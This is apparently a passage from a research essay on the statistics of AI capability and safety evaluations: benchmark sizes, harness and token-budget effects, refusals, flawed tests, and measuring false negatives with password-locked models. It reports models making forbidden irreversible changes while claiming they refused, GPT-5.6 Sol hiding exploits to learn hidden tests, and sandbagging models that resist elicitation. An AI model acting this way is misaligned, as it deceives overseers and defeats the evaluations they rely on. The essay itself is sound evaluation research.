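*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), by Bandana Kaur of the corporate research group APIsec Research Labs, applies similar arithmetic to safety benchmarks. One of these is AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If a model gives no harmful output in response to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass such a test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to less than 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined.

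Kaur doesn't conclude that benchmarks are worthless. If the rate that matters is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to meet the 5% standard, and seven of the eight benchmarks have at least that many. If the rate is 0.001%, a test would need about 300,000 prompts, more than the 100,000 that Kaur takes as the practical limit.

For 520 prompts and a choice between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur calculates that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results favour the lower rate, so this does not mean that a clean result outweighs a sign of danger. At 1% the evaluator should expect about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one is about seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, and seeing none is about 14 times as likely. Kaur makes the same point later, and adds that a reproducible harmful output shows that the model can produce it, which is a separate question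 from how often it does.

These figures measure harmful outputs, which depend on both a model's capabilities and its tendency to refuse. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus but always refuses would score zero on all 520 prompts. The test would provide no evidence about the capability, which would remain if someone removed the refusals by further training. Once the evaluator has dealt with refusals, the same arithmetic applies to capabilities, with attempts at a task in place of prompts and the success rate in place of the harm rate.

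### Attempts that resemble one another

All of these calculations treat the attempts as independent. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one safely will probably handle the others safely too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

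Kaur's example has groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur describes this as a rough correction and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each group have its own success rate. With the same inputs, that model gives an upper bound of about 1.2%. Both bounds are at least twice what a developer would get by treating all the prompts as independent.

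Developers don't always publish enough to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which says that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts led to a harmful response, not how many responses were harmful. A reader can calculate that between 0.3% and 3.1% of such prompts produce a harmful response at least once in five tries, but can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience. In the nine developers' reports that Kaur reviewed, only one result came with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

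When a human expert tests a model, the prompts are deliberately linked. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the model's last reply, has made one attempt in Kaur's terms. A second attempt requires starting again with a different person or from a fresh state. Counting the 100 prompts as 100 failed attempts would give an upper bound of 3% on the model's success rate, but one failed attempt gives an upper bound of 95%.

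A single skilled attempt can be informative if such attempts usually succeed against dangerous models and rarely against acceptable ones. Kaur supposes that an expert succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. An evaluator using fixed prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to learn as much. But the 90% is invented, and an evaluator would have to measure the real rate on models known to have the capability.

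### An actor who keeps trying

After n failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate implies that an actor who makes N independent attempts could have a chance of succeeding at least once as high as:

1 − 0.05^(N/n)

If an evaluator has seen 520 failures and no successes, an actor who makes 500 attempts and can recognise a success may still have a 94% chance of at least one. An evaluator who makes about as many attempts as the actor can never get this figure much lower, however many attempts they both make.

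The table shows how many failures in a row the evaluator needs to keep the actor's chance below a chosen limit, with 95% confidence.

| Attempts the actor can make | Chance below 50% | Chance below 10% | Chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29 | 299 |
| 10 | 44 | 285 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 433 | 2,844 | 29,808 |
| 500 | 2,161 | 14,217 | 149,037 |

To put an upper bound of 10% on the actor's chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator needs about 28 failed test attempts for every attempt the actor can make, or about 14,200 if the actor can make 500. An evaluator might be able to run that many on a short coding task with automatic scoring. At 100 million tokens per attempt, as in AISI's network range, they would use up to 1.4 trillion tokens.

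The 94% is an upper limit on the actor's chance of success, not a prediction. An evaluator who initially thought every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would put that chance at 49% after 520 failures. An evaluator with good reason to think the model was far from having the capability would put it much lower, but most of the reassurance would then come from that reason rather than from the test.

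The actor's attempts can be correlated too. If a model fails because it lacks one essential piece of knowledge, the actor's 500th attempt will fail for the same reason as the first, and the formula overstates the danger. The evaluator can allow for this by treating a whole campaign of 500 attempts as one trial. Showing that such a campaign succeeds less than 10% of the time takes 29 failed campaigns, or 14,500 attempts. This is almost the same number as before, but the evaluator no longer has to assume that attempts within a campaign are independent.

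### What one clean run misses

Some audits of AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only answering questions, run each task once. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, August 2026) measured how often a single run misses a problem. It reported 2,128 runs in which nine models from six families worked on up to 20 office tasks in a simulated company database. A program compared the database before and after each run and recorded damage if the model had made an unauthorised, irreversible change. In one task, for example, the model was supposed to wait for a board's approval before advancing a change request.

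Khurdi first tested four models and found 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in at least one run. On average, each combination was clean in 80% of its runs. In a second group of three models, he found only five such combinations, which were clean in 57.5% of their runs on average. He had decided in advance that he needed at least eight, so he reports the second figure as too weak to confirm the first. Those five combinations caused damage in 42 runs in total, but none caused damage in every run.

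Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run of the task would show no damage 84% of the time, and an auditor would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once. If the true rate is about 5%, the lower end of the confidence interval, the auditor would need more than 50 runs.

The 80% probably understates the problem, because Khurdi could include only combinations in which he had seen damage. Each task ran 8 to 32 times per model in most cases, so a combination that causes damage once in 100 runs would usually have shown none and been left out of the average.

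Khurdi's tasks test whether a model breaks rules, not whether it has a dangerous capability. But a capability that appears in 16% of attempts is as easy to miss in a single run as rule-breaking that occurs at the same rate, and an actor who can try again has no reason to stop after one attempt. The results also depend on how the auditor scores the runs. Models from one family made the forbidden change while stating that they had refused, so an auditor who read only the transcripts would have recorded those runs as safe.

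### When the attempts are made by people

Evaluators also test whether a model helps people. In these tests, each participant counts as one attempt, however many questions they ask. The 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cited is the largest of this kind in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn tasks that mimic the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

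The main measure was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

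The researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. This null result doesn't exclude uplift, and on balance the evidence suggests a modest amount. The result applies only to novices using models from mid-2025, and the researchers acknowledge that these participants may not have got the best out of them.

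Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to stop reporting such results as "no significant difference". They recommend an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides before the study how much uplift would be too much, then tests whether the data exclude it. Such a test usually checks for both a large decrease and a large increase, but only the increase matters for a rule-out claim, so it becomes the same kind of one-sided test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

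They give fivefold uplift as an example of such a concern. Hong and colleagues' trial rules out an effect that large, since the top of its interval is well below five, but it does not rule out twofold uplift. The conclusion therefore depends on the limit chosen, and five is a generous limit. A model could raise novices' success rate from 6.6% to 30% and still count as adding nothing of concern. By the standard approximate formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 33% with 95% power takes about 45 people in each group, fewer than this trial had. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% takes about 440 in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

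## Why do evaluations miss capabilities that a model has?

Suppose two evaluators test models that would succeed in 10% of attempts with the actor's best elicitation. Evaluator A's methods halve every model's success rate, to 5%. As in the earlier example, evaluator B's methods match the actor's for 80% of models but elicit no successes from the other 20%. Both evaluators report "detected" after a single success. The table shows how often each wrongly reports "not detected".

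| Attempts per model | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 48% |
| 50 | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 20% |
| 500 | Under 0.001% | 20% |

More attempts reduce A's misses, which are random, but not B's, which are systematic because the same models fail every time for the same reason. After ten attempts, B looks like the better evaluator, but after 100, A misses almost nothing and B still misses one capable model in five. A run of failures looks the same in both cases, and a bound such as "below 1% after 299 failures" covers only the random misses.

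B would do better to use some of the attempts on a different procedure. If the second procedure also fails on 20% of models, independently of the first, the two together miss 4%, but they still miss 20% if they share a flaw and fail on the same models.

### The software around the model

A language model needs software, called a harness, to play a game or attack a network. The harness shows the model the situation, carries out the actions it chooses and controls how much of its earlier work it can see.

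ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions they take with a human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

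OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six with OpenAI's harness. An evaluator who had repeated that game many times in the official harness would probably have recorded a long run of failures.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a large gap too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results for a newer model in two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

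| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score is 62.7% in the Standard runs and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter runs, and at low effort the gap widens to 80 percentage points. The low-effort Standard runs cost about $38,000, compared with about $21,000 for the Provider Adapter runs, so high spending is not evidence of thorough elicitation.

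ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats every company's models alike, which is a good reason to use it for ranking them. But a rule-out claim is about what an actor could get from one model, and OpenAI recommends its two settings to every developer who pays for access.

A harness can also lack a tool that the task requires. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark about judging scientific ideas, tests models with and without tools for examining a fixed collection of evidence. On one family of questions, accuracy rose from near zero to roughly two-thirds with tools. The gain varied widely between families, so an evaluator can't infer from one task how much a missing tool matters on another.

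### Token budgets

Most evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use in each attempt. If the limit is too low, the model runs out before it can finish. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The simulated network attack "The Last Ones" is a clearer case. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Suppose an evaluator has a billion tokens to use. A hundred attempts at 10 million tokens each would probably all fail, and the evaluator would report an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. The same billion tokens would allow ten attempts at 100 million each. AISI used that limit on its ranges, and the newer version of Claude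 Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs for a cyber or software task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and full-scale attacks are usually long. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task it estimated the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. If the danger threshold were an 8-hour task, a test with the lower limit would not detect the capability, but one with the higher limit would.

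AISI acknowledges that its 2.5 million token limit understates what models can do. It keeps the limit because models would otherwise succeed so often on its short tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes sense for comparing models but would be a bad choice for ruling out a capability. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

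Cost is a weak reason to set a low token limit on tasks like these. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60, so an amateur could afford dozens of runs. An evaluator pays more mainly because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and many repeats.

More tokens don't always improve results. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking where results stop rising. This test is sensible, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that results can also level off because the evaluator limited the number of turns or the time.

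The same study let models submit up to 999 answers in each attempt, and in half of its main runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark where the researchers studied it. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit has worked, so an evaluator who accepts one answer and gives no feedback may set a harder task than the hacker faces.

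### Refusals

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, but evaluators often score it as a failure. Anthropic screens requests to Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and let a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable 5 refused. The combined score was 93.18%. Counting the refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

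Neither figure measures Fable 5. The difference between them is the 37.6% of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4%. It got at least 89% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it refused is unknown, and those may well have been the ones closest to dangerous subjects. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and most rule-out claims concern those two areas.

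The problem continued with the next version. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, or 79.03% if tasks that needed help from another model count as failures.

Refusal rates also depend on the harness. The biology software company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of one biology benchmark in a harness called Pi but 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score with a refusal rate from a different harness or model.

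Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on who the claim is about. Refusals are an obstacle for an amateur using a public chatbot, although the evaluator still has to check how easily the amateur could get around them. Someone who steals the model can retrain it to stop refusing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, therefore suggest giving evaluators more access than the public gets, including models without safety training and the ability to train them further. For instance, METR received the final model and a version it calls "railfree" for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

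*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score measured without safeguards describes a model the public can't access. This objection is fair if the score is meant to help customers choose a product, but much weaker if it is meant to show what a thief could do with the model.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. A model gets a description of a fault and the existing code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

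In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three, and models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

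The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 had trouble with. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, the 82 flawed ones would be 16% of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so flawed problems could have caused most of the remaining failures.

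Models can pass flawed tests if they have seen the answers. The problems come from public code, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* later gave Fable 5 a score of 95%. If Vals AI used all 500 problems, Fable 5 passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of those passes may have come from memorized answers and others from good guesses. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by assuming that every model fails the flawed problems.

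OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some of these tasks have lenient tests that pass incomplete fixes, which inflates scores instead of hiding capabilities. The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

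Flawed tasks are a bigger problem for a rule-out claim when the evaluation has few tasks. If a third of the tasks in a large set reject every correct answer, a capable model can still succeed on the rest. But an evaluation of a dangerous capability may depend on one or two long tasks, so a single bad scoring rule can make success impossible.

### Cheating

The evaluator also has to decide how to treat right answers that a model reaches by cheating. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on this choice. If a danger threshold were set at 60 hours, counting cheating as failure would put the model below it, since even the top of the 95% interval is then 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts would put the model above it, with an estimate of 71 hours.

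METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This stops a model from getting credit for work it hasn't done, which is cautious when the claim is that the model is capable. When the claim is that the model is incapable, the same rule favours the developer, because a model that copied the answer might have been able to solve the problem honestly. Discarding these attempts isn't a good solution either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative and made its estimate highly uncertain.

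More runs of the same tasks would narrow each interval but wouldn't show which rule is right. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would help more. METR thinks the prompt and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could change those too.

In a cybersecurity evaluation, some of the cheating might be evidence of a dangerous capability. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. An evaluator who recorded only "task failed" would lose evidence that the model can exploit weaknesses in a computer system.

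### Which faults would laboratory controls catch?

Most of these faults resemble ones that food laboratories already know how to look for.

| Fault in an AI evaluation | Similar fault in a laboratory | Would a routine control catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken tool | Missing reagent | Yes, a known positive would fail |
| Refusal | Food ingredient that blocks the copying of DNA | Yes, the internal control would fail |
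| Scoring that rejects some correct answers | Test that doesn't recognise some strains | Yes, with a varied panel of strains |
| Too few tokens | Injured cells that need longer to grow | Only if the control contains injured cells |
| Harness that suits some models badly | Broth that works badly with some foods | Only if the control uses a similar food |

Evaluators could copy the first three controls fairly easily. They could check that every tool works before a run. They could report a refusal as "no result", as a laboratory does when its internal control fails, and then find another way to run the task.

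Checking an evaluation's scoring requires more than one correct answer. The hidden tests in SWE-bench accept the original programmer's fix by design, so checking them with that fix alone would not have revealed the problem with the tests that required "get_annotation". A laboratory that validated a *Salmonella* test on one strain would have the same problem, which is why the FDA requires 100 serotypes. The equivalent check for an AI evaluation would use correct solutions from several people who haven't seen the scoring rules.

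The last two faults are harder to catch because an easy control can succeed while the real test fails. Healthy *Salmonella* from a fresh culture may grow well in a broth where injured cells barely recover, so in validation studies laboratories weaken the bacteria or store the spiked food before testing it. In an AI evaluation, a model that completes a one-hour task within 2.5 million tokens shows that the software works, but the token budget may still be too small for a 20-hour attack. The control task has to be about as long and difficult as the dangerous one.

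The choice of control model also affects whether a check detects a faulty harness. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning will lose more performance in a harness that discards that reasoning than a model that writes everything down. If the evaluator checks the harness only with the second kind of model, the harness will pass, and the evaluation may still miss the capability in the first kind. Testing the new model itself on easier tasks may not reveal the problem either. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which looks like a working set-up, and only a comparison with another harness showed how much the Standard harness had lowered its score.

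None of these controls would reliably catch a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to state explicitly that they assume their elicitation was adequate, and to justify that assumption to outside experts. They think developers may be able to justify it for misuse, because an evaluator with better access than the public can try to outdo the people who might misuse the model. They see no current way to justify it for harm that a model might cause on its own, because the evaluator then has no person to outdo and has to get close to the limit of what the model can do without knowing where that limit is.

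## Can the false-negative rate of a capability evaluation be measured?

A food laboratory measures the false-negative rate, β, on samples it has contaminated itself, and an AI evaluator can do the same with models. The evaluator collects models known to have the capability, runs the complete evaluation on each, and counts how often the final result is "not detected".

Each model counts as one sample, however many attempts it makes. The evaluator has to fix the prompts, token budget, scoring rules and definition of "detected" before starting. The staff who run the tests shouldn't know which models are capable, because an engineer who knows that a model can break into the network will keep adjusting the software until it does, and will give up sooner on a model that may lack the ability. Including some models without the capability prevents the staff from assuming that every model has it, and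 also gives an estimate of the true-negative rate, s.

### Where to find capable models

A developer can train a model to show a capability only under a known condition, such as when the prompt contains a particular phrase, or password. Researchers call this a password-locked model. Its good performance with the password proves that it has the capability, and the evaluator then tests it without the password. Suppose the model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it. An elicitation method that raises the score without the password to 65% has recovered three-quarters of the hidden performance.

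A developer can also teach a model a harmless skill that stands in for the dangerous one, such as exploiting flaws in an invented operating system. The main advantage is that the developer can vary the training to try to produce models that succeed in 1%, 5% or 20% of attempts, and an evaluator needs such a range to draw a POD curve. But the stand-in is a good control only if it is about as hard to bring out as the dangerous skill, and checking that requires a model that has the dangerous skill.

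An older model can be used to test an evaluation if someone has since shown that it had the capability all along. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws, known as buffer overflows, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a later project, Naptime, gave the same model better software, it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and all of them with several attempts. An evaluator could run a new procedure on GPT-4 Turbo and see whether the result is closer to 5% or 100%. Evaluators could also use GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, two newer models that have completed AISI's simulated network attack. An evaluation of that kind of attack should detect the capability in both.

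Older models with capabilities that someone eventually found are the most realistic controls, because nobody deliberately hid those capabilities. But this sample leaves out models whose capabilities everyone missed, so the measured β will be too low.

### What elicitation recovers from locked models

There are few natural cases, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They password-locked three small base models (models before any specialised training) on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

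Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best with correct, high-quality examples. It recovered nearly all of the hidden performance on three of the four tasks. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of it, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. On the fourth task, explaining faults in code, the score stayed well below its level with the password. Training on one kind of problem usually recovered performance on other kinds too, which would help an evaluator who has examples for only part of a dangerous task.

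The method did worse when Greenblatt and colleagues used poor examples, taken from a weaker model's answers. The locked models then often stayed far below their full performance, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, because Anthropic had fine-tuned that model on examples from an earlier Claude.

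They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no examples. It recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faults, but only if the locked model already got some answers right. On mathematics, the models produced so few correct answers that there was little to reward.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested a way to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, without needing examples or rewards. The researchers made small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Such changes normally make a model worse, so a clear improvement suggests that it was sandbagging. One trial gave a clear signal 61% of the time for a Llama model and 100% for a Mistral model. At 61%, the chance that five independent trials would all miss the sandbagging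 is less than 1%.

An assessor needs the result for each model to estimate β, because two methods that recover the same average share of performance can have different values of β. A method that recovers three-quarters of the performance in every model may detect the capability in all of them. If a method instead recovers everything in three models and nothing in a fourth, its average is also three-quarters, but it misses the capability in one model out of four.

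*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives such results for four locked Mistral models. Two are ordinary password-locked models, and two had further training meant to make them resist elicitation. Hofstätter and colleagues had used both types in 2025. "Instruct" marks the versions trained to follow instructions. In the last column of the table, a model counts as detected if its accuracy exceeds 45%, a cut-off invented for illustration. Any cut-off from 40% to 50% gives the same counts.

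| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Resistant, base | Resistant, instruct | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% | 3 of 4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% | 2 of 4 |
| Random noise | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% | 1 of 4 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% | 1 of 4 |
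| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% | 3 of 4 |

Niyigaba and colleagues developed the last method themselves. It works on attention heads, the components that pass information between the words of a text. It finds the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms, and trains adjustments only to those.

None of the six methods detects all four models, and even together they miss the resistant instruct model. The paper doesn't give the models' scores with the password, so it is unclear whether this is a real miss. If the resistant instruct model couldn't score much above 39% under any conditions, it was a bad control. A food laboratory would have the same problem if the bacteria it added to a sample had died before the test.

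Fine-tuning did much worse here than in the 2024 study, probably because it had fewer examples. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. If this explanation is right, β depends on the number of examples, which an evaluator might not think to report.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) comes closest to a direct count of misses. Its method resets one part of a locked model's internal state to the value that part has when the model answers honestly. The method recovered the capability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The five failures give a miss rate of 15%, with an upper bound of about 29% if the runs were independent. To use the method on a new model, an evaluator would first need an honest answer to take the value from, and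 may not be able to get one.

### Can testers tell which models are holding back?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test of human evaluators that AISI ran with colleagues from FAR.AI, a research organisation, and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify those two. In the first phase, with 160 person-hours available, the second team identified one of the two, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the three normal models. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the one they had missed but still misclassified three of the five.

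One miss in two gives a measured β of 50%, but the result is compatible with any rate from about 3% to 97%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, five of them from a practice game, and one team of testers are too few to estimate detection rates. The false alarms are at least as worrying as the miss, because testers who flag every model will never miss a capable one, but their warnings carry no information.

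The task also differs from a capability evaluation. The testers had to judge whether a model was holding back, which is harder than eliciting its best performance because training can also improve models that aren't holding back. A capability evaluator doesn't need to explain why a model's score rose.

### How many models are enough?

The bound that a laboratory uses after a study with no misses also applies here, with models in place of samples. The table gives the 95% upper bound on β.

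| Independent capable models tested | No misses | One miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 29 | 10% | 15% |

An evaluation that detects the capability in all five of five models known to have it could still miss almost half of all capable models. Making more attempts on the same five models doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

The models also have to be independent. Variants of one base model are not, because they share their training data, their design and nearly all of their weights, so a prompt or harness that works well for one will probably work well for the others. Similarly, filling 50 tubes from one culture of *Salmonella* does not test 50 strains.

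A method's effect can vary greatly between base models. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told four models to underperform on a test of general knowledge, then put five solved examples in the prompt. The examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 46 percentage points and lowered Mistral-24B's by 9. An evaluator who had tried the method on 30 variants of Qwen3-32B might have recorded no misses and learned nothing about the method's failure on Mistral-24B.

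The design effect, the correction for prompts that resemble one another, also gives a rough estimate of how many independent models a set of variants counts as. Suppose an evaluator tests 11 variants of each of three base models and detects the capability in all 33. If the results were independent, the upper bound on β would be 9%. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same base model, the 33 count as about 5.5 independent models, and the bound is 42%. If variants of the same base model always give the same result, the 33 count as only three, and the bound is 63%. The 33 runs in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* also come from three base models, so the true miss rate could be well above 29%.

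Variants of one base model can still give different results. In the table of Mistral models, starting the answer for the model gave 61% accuracy on one resistant model and 25% on the other. The variants' results are therefore not perfectly correlated, but nobody has measured the correlation well enough to use it in a calculation.

The locked models in these studies come mainly from six families: DeepSeek, Gemma, GPT-OSS, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. If a method worked on every family, and each family counted as one independent model, the upper bound on the false-negative rate would still be 39%. An evaluator would have trouble finding 29 separately trained models near the frontier, let alone 29 that have a particular dangerous capability.

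A developer could avoid this problem if the claim concerns only one model. The developer could make copies of the new model, hide a different harmless skill in each, and give them to the evaluator with the original, much as a laboratory spikes a portion of a new food and tests it alongside the unspiked sample. If the evaluator found all 29 hidden skills in 29 copies, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 10% for skills of that kind in that model. Sharing a base model helps here, because the copies respond to the evaluator's prompts and software much as the original does. The result would not apply to next year's model, and its validity would still depend on whether a hidden skill resembles a natural one.

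### Do made controls resemble natural ones?

Months in dry cocoa powder can injure *Salmonella* cells, while a fresh laboratory culture contains few injured cells. By the POD formula, a perfect method detects 95% of portions that contain an average of three healthy cells. If only a third of the cells can still grow in the broth, it detects 63%. A laboratory that validated the method only with fresh cells would then expect 5 negatives in every 100 portions but get 37.

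Laboratories allow for this by weakening or ageing their spiked samples. This works because microbiologists know what damages bacteria in food and can reproduce that damage. AI researchers know much less about why a capability stays hidden in an ordinary model.

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why their locked models may be easier to unlock than natural cases. A locked model follows a simple rule about when to do well, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. A locked model was also trained specifically to do the task well, which may make good performance easier to elicit. Finally, it gives some correct answers for reinforcement learning to build on, while an ordinary model might give none.

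They tested one part of this concern with very small models that learned 32 made-up functions, a harmless stand-in skill. Some models had the lock from the start of training, while others acquired it later. All of them eventually unlocked, but those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples. An evaluator who used only enough examples to unlock the models locked later would have missed the skill in those locked from the start.

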